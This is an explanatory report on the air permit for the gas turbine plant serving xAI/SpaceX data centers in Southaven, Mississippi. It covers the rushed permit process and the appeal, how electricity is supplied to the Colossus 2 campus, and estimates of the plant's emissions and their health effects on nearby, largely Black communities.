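MDEQ was working to a deadline before the public saw the draft permit. On December 22, 2025, Jeffrey Bland of its permits division sent EPA the first version and asked for any comments by January 6, 15 days later and after the Christmas and New Year holidays. He wrote that the "directive from my upper management" was to publish the draft by January 15. On January 14, EPA staff referred in an email to a "rush to get this permit finalized." SELC obtained the messages, and Rozier reported them on the day of the vote.

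MDEQ's communications director, Jan Schaefer, replied that the emails were about scheduling. She said the company's construction timeline depended partly on the one-year limit for temporary turbines, so managers had asked whether the draft could be ready in January if the technical review was complete.

The emails show that managers set a date, and Schaefer's explanation confirms that the company's needs influenced it. The emails do not show that MDEQ skipped a required step or that EPA objected to the result. The one-year limit was a weak reason to hurry, because the state had set it and later relaxed it for 13 turbines.

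The draft came out on January 16, a day after Bland's target. Residents had until February 17 to read hundreds of pages of technical material and comment. Five days into that period, an ice storm hit the region and closed local schools for at least a week. On February 2, a group of civil rights and environmental organizations asked for more time, and MDEQ refused, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). The comment period lasted 32 days, which probably met the federal minimum, generally 30 days.

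The comment period ended with a public hearing in Southaven that lasted two and a half hours. A couple of hundred people attended. About 30 residents spoke against the permit and, as Rozier reported, nobody spoke in favor of it. The day before the hearing, SELC released a study of the plant's likely health effects, led by a Harvard scientist.

On Thursday, March 5, MDEQ announced that the board would vote on Tuesday, March 10. It released its response to the public comments on Saturday, March 7, which left one business day to read it. The NAACP and its partners said that board members received a 1,600-page document on the public's opposition only days before the meeting. The board met in Jackson, nearly three hours' drive from Southaven, at 9 a.m. on the day of the federal primary election.

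The NAACP asked MDEQ to move the meeting by at least a week and hold it somewhere easier for DeSoto County residents to reach. Abre' Conner, who directs its environmental work, accused MDEQ of forcing Black and low-income residents to choose between voting and protecting their air. Chris Wells, MDEQ's executive director, replied that the board always meets on the second Tuesday of the month and that it had received all the comments.

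Wells explained why the board met that day, but not why this permit had to be on the March agenda. Waiting for the next regular meeting, on April 14, would have delayed the company by five weeks and given the board and the public time to read the responses. The company could still have run its temporary turbines, since the oldest had until August under MDEQ's exemption.

The board has seven appointees from state agencies. On March 10, all six members present voted for the permit; David Snodgrass of the state Oil and Gas Board was absent. Mayo thanked MDEQ for helping xAI "lead the global AI race" and said the company had worked "closely and transparently" with the agency and EPA.

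Residents had found the company much harder to reach. Jason Haley, who lives next to the site, told the board that he could contact xAI only through the mayor. After the vote, Mayo declined to answer reporters' questions and gave them only his X account as contact information.

The short notice is a weaker ground for overturning the permit than the arguments about ozone and the missing turbines. MDEQ published a draft, took comments, held a hearing near the plant and responded in writing. A court could find the pace unreasonable, but it would probably want evidence that more time would have changed the decision. The speed is a better reason to examine the technical work closely than to overturn the permit.

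### The appeal and the November hearing

The NAACP, the Safe and Sound Coalition (a group of Southaven residents) and the nonprofit Young, Gifted & Green appealed through SELC on April 9, just inside the 30 days that state law allows for requesting a formal hearing. Their main grounds were the flawed modelling and the missing offsets, and they also criticized the speed of the decision. Patrick Anderson, the SELC lawyer, said the permit failed to show that pollution from the 41 turbines "won't hurt air quality."

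Two of the groups had already lost a similar case in Tennessee. In December 2025, the Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board voted 6–1 to uphold a permit for 15 permanent turbines at Colossus 1, after a seven-hour hearing that the Tri-State Defender described as heated at times. That board was reviewing a permit granted by the county health department, but in Mississippi the first appeal goes back to the Permit Board, which had to review its own decision.

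MDEQ took less than two months to go from the draft permit to the vote. The formal hearing took place on November 9 and 10, 2026, seven months after the appeal, and construction continued in the meantime.

*Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that after two days of testimony, the board upheld the permit, concluding that issuing it had not been a mistake. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* described the outcome as MDEQ ruling "in favor of itself." That description is fair in substance, although the Permit Board made the decision, not MDEQ's staff. The board had approved the permit on the staff's advice, and overturning it would have meant admitting a serious error about a plant that was already partly built.

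The board's decision is therefore modest evidence that the permit is sound, but it matters more for the next stage of the case. Under Mississippi law, the groups can appeal to the DeSoto County Chancery Court and then to the state Supreme Court. Judges in these courts do not normally redo a regulator's technical work. They consider whether substantial evidence supports the decision, whether it was arbitrary, and whether the agency stayed within its legal powers.

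That standard favors the board on the modelling, because MDEQ can cite its own experts and EPA's review. The groups have a better chance on the offsets, because a judge can decide more independently whether a state rule required them. Brown's ruling on the temporary turbines may also help the groups, though it does not bind the Permit Board or a state court.

If the groups win, the permit will probably go back to MDEQ for new modelling or an added offset requirement. A judge could also suspend the permit while the case is pending, but might hesitate once the turbines are supplying data centers.

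### The operating permit still to come

The permit that the board approved in March is a construction permit, although Floodlight called it an operating permit. Its emission limits also apply once the turbines run. A major source must normally apply for a Title V operating permit within a year of starting up.

A Title V permit usually sets few new emission limits. It puts all the existing ones into a single document, adds monitoring where the earlier rules have gaps, and requires the owner to report regularly and certify every year whether it has complied. The owner also pays an annual fee based on its emissions, as in the final permit that MDEQ (2025) issued to an Entergy plant in Mississippi. At the February hearing, Whitlock said the construction permit already contained "compliance assurance mechanisms."

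Opponents will have another chance to object at the Title V stage. MDEQ must take public comments on the draft permit, and EPA then has 45 days to object to the proposed permit. If EPA does not object, the public can petition it to do so and challenge a refusal in federal court. EPA has often declined to reopen BACT decisions at this stage, so the process is better suited to improving monitoring than to changing the plant. The Title V permit could require the company to continuously measure emissions that were estimated for the construction permit.

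## How the electricity reaches the data centers, and whether it is enough

Once the temporary turbines are gone, MZX Tech will have about 1,200 MW of generating capacity at Stanton Road. The data centers around Colossus 2 probably needed more than that by the end of September 2026, and the company has kept adding buildings. In late November, Musk announced a connection to the public grid that would supply almost as much power as the permanent plant.

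### From the turbines to the chips

Gas turbines of these sizes usually generate electricity at about 13.8 kilovolts (kV). Carrying 1,200 MW at that voltage would take about 50,000 amperes and an impractical number of thick cables, so transformers at a power plant raise the voltage first. At 161 kV, which TVA uses for many of its regional lines, the same power needs only about 4,300 amperes. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so a given wire would lose less than a hundredth as much at 161 kV as at 13.8 kV.

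A substation at the data center lowers the voltage again, to a level suitable for the cables around the site. Smaller transformers beside each building reduce it to a few hundred volts, and power supplies in the racks convert the electricity to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

Private lines run from Stanton Road across the state line to Colossus 2, about a mile away. Gaffney describes the crossing but doesn't give the voltage. Lines at 161 kV would suit the load, though over such a short distance the company could also use several lower-voltage circuits.

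MACROHARDRR's electricity need never leave Mississippi. One set of lines and substations could serve it and Colossus 2 next door.

### What the batteries do

A training run spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips. They all calculate at the same time, then many of them wait while they exchange results, and then they all start again. Power use falls during each pause and rises again afterward, sometimes within a second. If the run crashes, most of the load can disappear at once.

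A power system must always generate as much electricity as its customers use. When use drops suddenly, the generators speed up and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. How fast it rises depends on the energy stored in their spinning parts, which for many generators equals about three seconds of full output. If 1,200 MW of such generators suddenly lost a tenth of their load, the frequency would initially rise at 60 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 3) = 1 hertz per second.

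Protective equipment usually disconnects generators when the frequency is a few hertz from normal, so the turbines' controls would have only seconds to cut the fuel. The same drop in demand would barely change the frequency on the eastern US grid, which has hundreds of times as much generation running, so the problem is much worse for a data center that runs on its own power plant.

Batteries can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second. They absorb power when the chips pause and return it when the chips restart, so the load on the turbines stays nearly steady. (Operators can also keep idle chips busy with pointless calculations, but that wastes electricity.)

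Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) reported in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, published by SemiAnalysis in November, that 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries were "already being installed" at Colossus 2, with more to come. They expect the site to have the largest battery installation in the world. SpaceXAI's own figure in September was 3.3 gigawatt-hours, according to *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on an investors' website. Satellite images from July 11 showed 720 containers of Tesla's Megapack batteries. The 5.9 gigawatt-hour figure probably includes batteries that were not yet working.

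Smoothing the load uses very little of the batteries' 5.9 gigawatt-hours. Nvidia's GB300, the main chip at Colossus 2, comes in racks of 72 that draw roughly 135 kilowatts at full load, so 220,000 chips need about 410 megawatts. If all of them cut their power use by half for ten seconds, the batteries would have to absorb about 0.6 megawatt-hours, or one ten-thousandth of their capacity.

The company must therefore have other uses in mind. The batteries' full 5.9 gigawatt-hours could supply 1,200 MW for just under five hours. That could keep the data centers running through a short interruption in the gas supply, or reduce how much power they draw from the grid on a hot afternoon. With suitable electronics, the batteries could also restart the permanent plant, which will have no black-start engines. They can't make up for a lasting shortage of generation, because they need recharging.

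### The rules for a private line between two states

Under the Federal Power Act, electricity generated in Mississippi and used in Tennessee counts as interstate, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission normally regulates the lines that carry it. But the Act exempts lines for electricity "consumed wholly by the transmitter." MZX Tech owns both the Stanton Road plant and the Colossus 2 property, according to a Memphis Commercial Appeal report summarized in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), so the exemption seems to apply.

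State utility law probably doesn't apply to the private supply either. Mississippi regulates companies that provide electricity "to or for the public for compensation," and Tennessee's definition of a public utility also depends on public use. A company that generates electricity only for its own buildings doesn't supply the public, so it avoids a utility's rate cases and service obligations.

Two business arrangements make the exemption less certain. SpaceXAI rents out computing at Colossus 2 to other companies, including Anthropic, so they also benefit from the power. But they pay for computing, and it isn't obvious that SpaceXAI is selling them electricity when it runs the servers itself. The joint venture with Solaris could matter more. If the venture owns turbines and sells their output to MZX Tech, MZX Tech is buying power from another company. The exemption should be easier to defend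 if the venture only leases the turbines to MZX Tech.

The new grid connection may also bring the company under federal reliability standards, which can apply to large users of the high-voltage grid as well as to utilities. A 1959 law largely confines TVA to the area that it and its local distributors served in 1957. Entergy, a private utility, serves part of DeSoto County, so TVA may not be allowed to supply every SpaceXAI building in Southaven. The company may not need TVA to supply them all, because more of the output from Stanton Road can stay in Mississippi if TVA supplies the buildings in Memphis.

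### What each site gets from the grid

Colossus 1 almost certainly receives no power from Southaven. It is several miles from Stanton Road and has its own power from TVA, delivered by Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), and from 15 permitted turbines in Memphis rated at about 247 MW in total.

TVA approved the power supply to xAI in November 2024. Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said the agency had an obligation to serve and could not refuse MLGW's request (LPM, 2024). But TVA could set conditions, and it required xAI to use less power when regional demand was high. A first substation could deliver 150 MW, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*, and a second was to raise the total to 300 MW. The site also had 150 MW of Megapack batteries.

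In February 2026, TVA's board authorized up to 150 MW more for xAI through MLGW, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. Deliveries that summer were well below the authorized total. The Commercial Appeal reported in August that MLGW supplied less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined.

Nearly all of that probably went to Colossus 1. The research group Epoch AI put the combined computing load of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at about 1,290 MW in September, including 946 MW at Colossus 2, according to Heffernan. This leaves about 344 MW for Colossus 1. Cooling might raise its total to about 400 MW, roughly what its turbines and 150 MW from MLGW can provide. Colossus 2 can't have received much power from MLGW, so it depended on Stanton Road.

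By August, the company wanted TVA to supply the Colossus 2 campus directly, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. On August 20, TVA's board approved an item listed in its press release only as "Load Greater than 100 megawatts" (TVA, 2026). The Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech. TVA's Dan Pratt told the newspaper that SpaceXAI would build the necessary lines and transformers and pay a new rate for large data centers, which the newspaper described as a 10 percent increase.

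On November 29, Musk wrote on X that the company was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt," or 500 kV, for "almost a gigawatt of additional power." Voltgrid News pointed out that TVA had not confirmed the voltage or the amount, and that "connecting" does not mean the line is live. TVA then welcomed SpaceX in a post that mentioned the batteries on the site. The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) took this to mean that power was flowing.

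TVA's post is good evidence that the connection exists, but Musk is still the only source for the amount. A 500 kV line can easily carry a gigawatt, but TVA may not be able to spare that much all day in every season. A gigawatt is about a quarter of the 4,120 MW of new generating capacity that TVA said in August it was building. The supply may also start small and grow as the company installs transformers, which at this voltage often take years to obtain.

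The Southaven buildings appear to get almost all their electricity from the Stanton Road plant. Entergy may supply some power for uses such as offices or construction, but there is little sign that it supplies more. Harress wrote about both Entergy and SpaceXAI in one article, but the part about Entergy covered its customers' bills and a Meta data center in Louisiana.

### How much power the buildings need

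SpaceX reports its AI capacity as "nameplate compute draw," the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each can use. The total rose from 0.4 gigawatts in June 2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026). It reached 1.7 gigawatts on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Subtracting 344 megawatts for Colossus 1 leaves about 1,360 megawatts, presumably nearly all around Colossus 2.

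Musk's chip counts give a similar result. On September 25 he wrote that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips, most of them GB300s, and would have another 220,000 in operation the following week. If all 770,000 chips used as much power as a GB300, they would need about 1,440 MW. He expected 220,000 more in November and, "if we get lucky," another 220,000 by late December. Each batch would add about 410 MW.

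Those batches may match particular buildings. Musk said in July that MiniHard, a new hall beside Colossus 2, would hold 220,000 GB300s. In late October he said Gun Range would be running by the end of November and Spam in December, the same months as the last two batches. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) describes both as additions to Colossus 2 on the Mississippi side.

Gun Range appears to be the building, about 660,000 square feet in size, that Southaven approved in September for 8425 Tulane Road, opposite the power plant. Strebig reported that police and firefighters used to train there, which would explain the name. Spam is named after a SPAM meat factory that it will eventually replace.

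| Building | Location | Status | Computing load (MW) | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Running since January 2026 | 946, projected to reach 1,531 in early 2027 | September 2026 | Epoch AI, in Heffernan |
| MiniHard | Beside Colossus 2, Memphis | Built in about five months | About 410, estimated from 220,000 chips | July 2026 | Musk, in Heffernan |
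| MACROHARDRR | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Chips still being installed in September 2026 | No separate figure | | Heffernan |
| Gun Range | Apparently 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven | Due by the end of November 2026 | About 410, if it holds the November batch | September 2026 | Musk, in Heffernan |
| Spam | Site of a meat factory, Southaven | Due in December 2026 | About 410, if it holds the December batch | September 2026 | Musk, in Heffernan |

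Adding the loads in the table could count some chips twice, because Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 may include chips in the neighboring buildings. The state's January figure of nearly 2 gigawatts covered all of xAI's computing, so it doesn't give MACROHARDRR's load separately.

Musk's opening dates are targets. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected Gun Range to take about four months to build, even less time than MiniHard, but a lack of chips or power can still delay the opening of a finished building. They wrote that the company now builds so fast that it often identifies the power supply "mid-flight."

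### Supply against demand

Estimates of the computing load around Colossus 2 in early 2027 range from 1,531 MW, which Epoch projects, to about 2,180 MW, which is the September load of 1,360 MW plus both of Musk's later batches. SpaceX forecasts more than 2,000 MW across the company by the end of 2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves more than 1,650 MW, which falls between the two estimates.

Cooling, pumps and electrical losses might add 15 percent, a reasonable figure for a new liquid-cooled site. The total would then be 1,760 to 2,510 MW. Actual use could be lower because not every chip runs at full power all the time.

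The 58 temporary turbines still allowed in early December are expected to produce about 1,430 MW, and the 42 allowed after December 31 can provide about 1,200 MW. The table shows the December supply with and without the eight converted jet engines, the PE6000s, and the January supply with them, assuming they are running by then. Any finished Solar turbines would add more.

| Period | Supply from Stanton Road (MW) | Demand around Colossus 2 (MW) | Balance without the TVA link (MW) |
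|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | 1,430 to 1,810 | 1,560 to 2,040 | 610 short to 250 spare |
| January 1 to March 22, 2027 | 1,580 to 2,400 | 1,760 to 2,510 | 930 short to 640 spare |
| After mid-July 2027 | 1,200 | 1,760 to 2,510 | 560 to 1,310 short |

The 1,200 MW plant is therefore too small to meet the campus's demand. After July 2027, it would supply about two-thirds of that demand by the lower estimate and less than half by the higher one. Both estimates assume that the company adds no more chips in the first half of 2027, which is unlikely.

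The winter figures depend mostly on how quickly the company finishes the permanent plant. If all 41 turbines were running by January, Stanton Road could briefly generate 2,400 MW, twice its eventual output. The extra output would disappear during the spring as the temporary turbines reached their retirement dates.

In July, the company told the state that it needed 13 of its smallest turbines for longer to avoid a shutdown of its data centers. This claim is believable, because by the end of September the campus may have needed 1,560 MW, including cooling, while the temporary turbines could provide only about 1,430 MW even with those 13 included. Given that gap, either some permanent turbines were probably already generating by then, or the chips were using less than their rated power.

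### How the company could fill the gap

The TVA connection is the only announced source large enough to close most of the gap. With a full gigawatt from TVA, the campus would have about 2,200 MW after July 2027, which is 440 MW more than the lower estimate of demand but 310 MW less than the higher one. TVA's board is known to have exceeded 100 MW in August, but if TVA delivered only that much, the campus would be short by at least 460 MW.

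The grid would also provide a reserve, which matters because the permanent plant has almost none. A gigawatt from TVA could replace the output of 20 PE6000s, so a few broken turbines would no longer force the company to turn off chips. But TVA is likely to want the campus to use less power when regional demand peaks, as it did with Colossus 1. The batteries could make up the difference for a few hours.

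Adding more turbines at Stanton Road would be harder. The agreed order bars new temporary ones, and MZX Tech would need new permission for any permanent ones beyond the 41 that the construction permit covers. Heffernan lists the 900 MW venture with Solaris as a power source in addition to the permanent plant, but the venture may be supplying the plant's own Solar turbines.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SpaceX plans to relocate mobile turbines. Those leaving Southaven could run at another SpaceX site, but they could supply Colossus 2 only if that site were close enough for a private power line.

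Much of SpaceX's planned growth is outside Southaven. Musk expects the company's computing to be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report a newer company estimate of about 13. By their count, SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts of data centers under construction in early November. They had identified more than 9 gigawatts of data centers in all, compared with a little over 8 gigawatts of power under Musk's control. The company's power shortage therefore extends beyond Southaven, and new campuses could compete with Southaven for turbines.

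### The pledge at the White House

A week before Mississippi's Permit Board voted in March 2026, technology companies met President Trump at the White House and pledged to pay for the electricity their data centers use. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, promised that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts as the "primary source" for its supercomputer and said this "will be for every additional data center as well" (Wittenberg 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*).

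Although Shotwell literally promised 1.2 gigawatts for each data center, she probably meant that the company would generate most of the power for each new site itself, whatever the amount. If MACROHARDRR, MiniHard, Gun Range and Spam all count as additional data centers, the literal promise would require another 4.8 gigawatts, four times the capacity of the permanent plant. None of those buildings seems likely to use 1.2 gigawatts.

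On that reading, the company could still keep its promise at Colossus 2. The permanent plant's 1,200 MW is slightly more than Musk expects from TVA. IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026) reports that the gas plant is meant to remain the main source as the grid's share gradually rises. But the margin is small, so if the campus keeps growing and Stanton Road does not, the grid could soon supply more than half of its power.

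Shotwell's promise looks harder to keep in Arizona. Voltgrid News reports that SpaceX plans a campus in Cochise County that would take 6 gigawatts from the grid, and that the company has said it would pay for $3.6 billion in grid upgrades. Paying for the upgrades would fit the companies' general commitment at the White House, but running a data center mainly on grid power would not fit Shotwell's. SpaceX also plans a campus in Texas. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) reported that the plans for the two states included a gas plant and faced two votes on December 9.

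## What the turbines emit and what is known of the harm

Per megawatt-hour, the temporary turbines could emit about ten times as much NOx as the permit allows the permanent plant. Most lack the catalysts that the permanent turbines need to meet their limits. The effect on people nearby is much less certain. By early December 2026, neither the company nor the state appeared to have published measurements of the exhaust, and the studies of local harm either are forecasts or concern other turbines.

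### How the pollutants form

Natural gas is mostly methane, which burns to carbon dioxide and water. The more harmful pollutants come from side reactions. In the hottest parts of the flame, above roughly 1,500 °C, oxygen atoms break apart nitrogen molecules from the air and form nitric oxide (NO). This reaction speeds up so sharply with temperature that a few hot pockets can produce most of a turbine's nitrogen oxides (NOx). Much of the NO turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO2) after it leaves the stack. NO2 irritates the airways, and long exposure may contribute to asthma.

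Methane burns in stages, becoming formaldehyde, then carbon monoxide and finally carbon dioxide. If the gas cools before it finishes burning, near the wall of the combustion chamber or when the turbine runs at low load, some of it leaves as formaldehyde or carbon monoxide. A cooler flame makes less NOx but more formaldehyde and carbon monoxide.

Natural gas contains almost no ash, so the fine particles in a gas turbine's exhaust come from traces of sulfur, lubricating oil and partly burned fuel, which condense as the exhaust cools. More particles form downwind, where NOx turns into nitric acid, which combines with ammonia in the air. Large population studies link fine particles to heart attacks, lung disease and early death.

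### Water injection and catalysts

Injecting water cools the flame and can cut a turbine's NOx emissions from well over 100 ppm to about 25 ppm. The water must be pure, because minerals would build up on the blades.

SCR is more effective. The NAACP says in its complaint that controls of this standard could cut NOx from the turbines that lack SCR by about 90 percent or more. The equipment is bulky, which may be why the company didn't fit it to the larger turbines. On the SMT-130s, it includes a large box-shaped duct and a stack about three stories high.

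An oxidation catalyst removes carbon monoxide and much of the formaldehyde, but not NOx. Neither type of catalyst filters out fine particles.

At Stanton Road, the 14 SMT-130s have SCR and an oxidation catalyst, while the other 55 temporary turbines have only water injection. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality accepted in the agreed order that the 14 can meet the permanent plant's limits, but it based this on the manufacturer's specifications rather than tests of these units.

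The catalysts also took time to install. Five weeks after the first SMT-130s arrived, the company's consultant told MDEQ that SCR construction was complete on six of seven. The consultant also said that by November 5, 2025, all the Solar turbines then operating had both catalysts, and that the nine turbines due in December would not run until they had their controls.

All 14 turbines with catalysts must stop running by the end of December 2026, which leaves 42 that have only water injection. At 25 ppm and a full output of 1,200 MW, those 42 would emit NOx at a rate of about 4,750 tons a year. They could emit over 1,000 tons in the nearly twelve weeks before the next retirements, about two and a half times what the permanent plant is allowed to emit in a year. SpaceXAI has promised to invest in emission controls for all its mobile turbines, which would reduce these emissions considerably if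 the controls were SCR.

### Annual totals

In its complaint, the NAACP estimates what the first 27 turbines could emit if they ran all year. In later filings, it says the temporary fleet could emit over 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde. Reuters published its own calculation in July 2026, in a story The Star ran as *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). According to Stanciuc, Reuters used manufacturers' emission profiles for 30 turbines at Southaven and assumed that they ran continuously at 80 percent of capacity.

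WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported two estimates of nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from 59 turbines. The lower comes from xAI's own emission data, and the higher from an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project who identified the turbine models in aerial photographs. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) calculated the greenhouse gas emissions.

The permit for the permanent plant caps NOx at 423.39 tons a year, according to the NAACP. This equals an average of about 2.2 ppm and is roughly a third of the 1,300 tons of health-related pollutants in the application. The figure for fine particles comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026).

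| Source of emissions | NOx (tons) | Carbon monoxide (tons) | Formaldehyde (tons) | Fine particles (tons) | Greenhouse gases (million tons) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary turbines, NAACP complaint | 1,700 | 580 | 19 | 180 | | Maximum potential, alleged |
| 30 temporary turbines, Reuters in Stanciuc | 2,500 | 4,000 | 22 | | | Estimate at 80% of capacity |
| 59 temporary turbines, WPLN | 4,400 to 5,300 | | | | 7 to 8 | Estimates; greenhouse gases assume constant running |
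| Temporary fleet, later NAACP filings | over 5,000 | | 47 | | | Maximum potential, alleged |
| 41 permanent turbines | 423 | | | nearly 20 | over 6 | Permit limit for NOx, draft limit for particles, maximum potential for greenhouse gases |
| Cumberland coal plant, WPLN | 3,921 | | | | 9.4 | Actual emissions, from EPA data |

The table's figures for Southaven are estimates, while those for Cumberland, TVA's 2.4-gigawatt coal plant in Tennessee, are the plant's actual emissions. WPLN concludes that the Southaven turbines produce more NOx than any facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas. To emit more than Cumberland, the 59 turbines would have to emit between 74 and 89 percent of their estimated totals. They probably fell well short of that rate in early 2026, when imagery showed little more than half of them running. By September, the data centers may have needed all the power the turbines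 could generate, which made WPLN's claim much more plausible.

TVA's Allen plant is a closer comparison than Cumberland because it burns gas and is in south Memphis, while Cumberland is more than 150 miles from the city. In June the NAACP estimated that the Southaven site could emit about 26 times as much as Allen, according to Scientific American. Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared Reuters' total for 30 turbines with EPA data and found that those turbines alone would rank among the 25 US gas plants that emit the most NOx.

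Reuters' estimate of carbon monoxide emissions works out to about 133 tons per turbine, compared with 21 tons in the NAACP's complaint. Some of the gap arises because the NAACP's total includes 14 small SMT-130s, which have oxidation catalysts that reduce carbon monoxide. The rest probably comes from the emission rates used. Manufacturers often quote a rate they can guarantee, which may be well above what a turbine normally emits.

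The permanent plant's figure of nearly 20 tons of fine particles is suspiciously low. EPA's general emission factor for gas turbines gives about 340 tons for the gas the plant will probably burn. The NAACP's estimate for the temporary turbines is more than 20 times higher per megawatt-hour, and catalysts can't explain the difference. The press release may contain a misprint, or the limit may count only some of the particles. If neither is the case, the low figure supports the NAACP's objection that the draft permit underestimated fine particle emissions.

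### The health estimate of February 2026

SELC commissioned EmPower Analytics Group, a consultancy, to estimate the harm from the 41 permanent turbines. The study, led by Harvard-trained environmental health scientist Michael Cork, estimated the damage to health at $30 million to $44 million a year. It also found that fine particle concentrations could rise by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in some communities, with the largest increases in Whitehaven and Westwood in Tennessee and in Horn Lake and Southaven in Mississippi.

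Analysts usually make such estimates by modelling how a plant's emissions spread and react, then calculating how much extra particle pollution people in each neighborhood would breathe. They use risk figures from large population studies to estimate the resulting deaths and illnesses, and assign those a dollar value. US agencies have commonly valued preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. Deaths usually make up most of the total, so Cork's estimate probably corresponds to about three early deaths a year across the region.

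SELC compared the added risk in the worst-affected places to the average American's risk of dying from drunk driving, and this seems about right. An extra 0.5 micrograms would raise the death rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percent, based on common risk figures. About 900 in every 100,000 Americans die each year, so this would mean around three more deaths per 100,000 people each year, slightly below the rate for drunk driving.

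Opponents of the plant paid for the study, which is a reason to check its assumptions. Cork told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that his analyses of data centers and power plants had supported environmental law organizations. In the same month, *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026) assessed another project for the Piedmont Environmental Council. But the general method is well established, and the EPA long used similar calculations.

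The study's bigger limitation is that it estimates the harm from only the permanent turbines, not the temporary fleet, whose potential NOx emissions are more than ten times the permanent plant's limit. Congressman Cohen (2026), who represents Memphis, wrote to xAI's Brent Mayo that the study raised significant concerns about fine particles and public health.

### The earlier Memphis turbines

At TIME's request, a team at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville compared satellite readings of NO2 in South Memphis before and after June 2024. Average concentrations rose by 3 percent. Peak concentrations rose by 79 percent immediately around Colossus 1, the data center where xAI ran up to 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW.

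The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how much of the change came from the turbines. Satellites measure NO2 through a whole column of air, not just what people breathe at street level. Weather and traffic also change from year to year, and a peak can depend on a few still days. xAI announced the project in June 2024, but the NAACP's earliest date for turbines there is August, so the "after" period may include weeks before any of them ran.

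Researchers at the University of Memphis found that fine particles rose by about 1 percent and wrote that the turbines "had not measurably degraded air quality" in nearby neighborhoods (*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, reposted by AM 920 The Answer). Chunrong Jia, a professor at the same university, modelled the emissions using xAI's figures and found no threat to local air if those figures were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian (*Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*).

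The Memphis findings are compatible because turbines emit much more NOx than fine particles, so NO2 could rise near the site while particles hardly changed. They provide little evidence about Southaven, where the temporary fleet had four times the capacity of the one at Colossus 1. Jia noted that Colossus 1 is in the middle of a large area of vacant land, whereas the Stanton Road turbines are at the end of a residential street. The University of Memphis researchers warned that changing the equipment would change the emissions.

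### Readings near Southaven

Taylor Logsdon, who lives in the Colonial Hills neighborhood near the plant, installed three air monitors at her home. Scientific American reported that a preliminary analysis of four months of readings found fine particles above EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. The monitors could not show how much of the particle pollution came from the plant.

The result is surprisingly high. Exceeding the daily standard of 35 micrograms per cubic meter on a third of days would make Colonial Hills one of the most polluted neighborhoods in the country, and gas turbines alone are unlikely to cause that much pollution. Construction dust could have added to the readings, and home monitors often read too high in humid air. All three monitors were also at the same address, so their readings can't be used to compare the air downwind and upwind of the turbines. The readings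 are a good reason to install better instruments nearby, but they are poor evidence of how much pollution the turbines cause.

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) measures fine particles in DeSoto County at Hernando, roughly a dozen miles south of the plant. In July 2025, the month it exempted the temporary turbines, it asked for comments on its *Exceptional Events Demonstration for PM2.5 Exceedances in DeSoto County, Mississippi (2022-2024)* (2025). In it, MDEQ asks EPA to disregard some of the high readings at Hernando, all of which predate the turbines, because of events such as smoke. Federal rules allow this, since a state can't control a distant fire. But residents still breathed the smoke, and excluding those readings makes the area's usual air look cleaner in regulatory decisions.

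### Ozone and the people nearby

DeSoto County formally meets the ozone standard, although the NAACP says monitor readings there and in Memphis have been above it for several years. In an undated leaflet, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality singles out the county as a place that needs to keep ozone low. A monitor's official result is its fourth-highest daily reading of the year, averaged over three years, so a few hot, still days can determine whether an area passes.

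Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* notes that the American Lung Association gave DeSoto County an F for ozone in 2026 and a failing grade for particle pollution. The grades have no legal force. The Lung Association used ozone data from 2022 to 2024, so the grades show that the air was already poor before xAI came, but they don't show that the company made it worse.

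Nitric oxide (NO) from the turbines destroys ozone near the stacks, so neighbors are exposed mainly to nitrogen dioxide (NO2) and particles. The largest increase in ozone may occur downwind in another county.

Black residents make up a larger share of the population near the plant than in the surrounding counties. Within five miles, they are about 46 percent of the population on the DeSoto County side, compared with 33 percent countywide, Reuters found. On the Tennessee side, they are about 94 percent, compared with 52 percent for Shelby County. Estimated asthma rates are above the county level in 27 of the 28 census tracts within that radius, and rates of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease are higher in 24.

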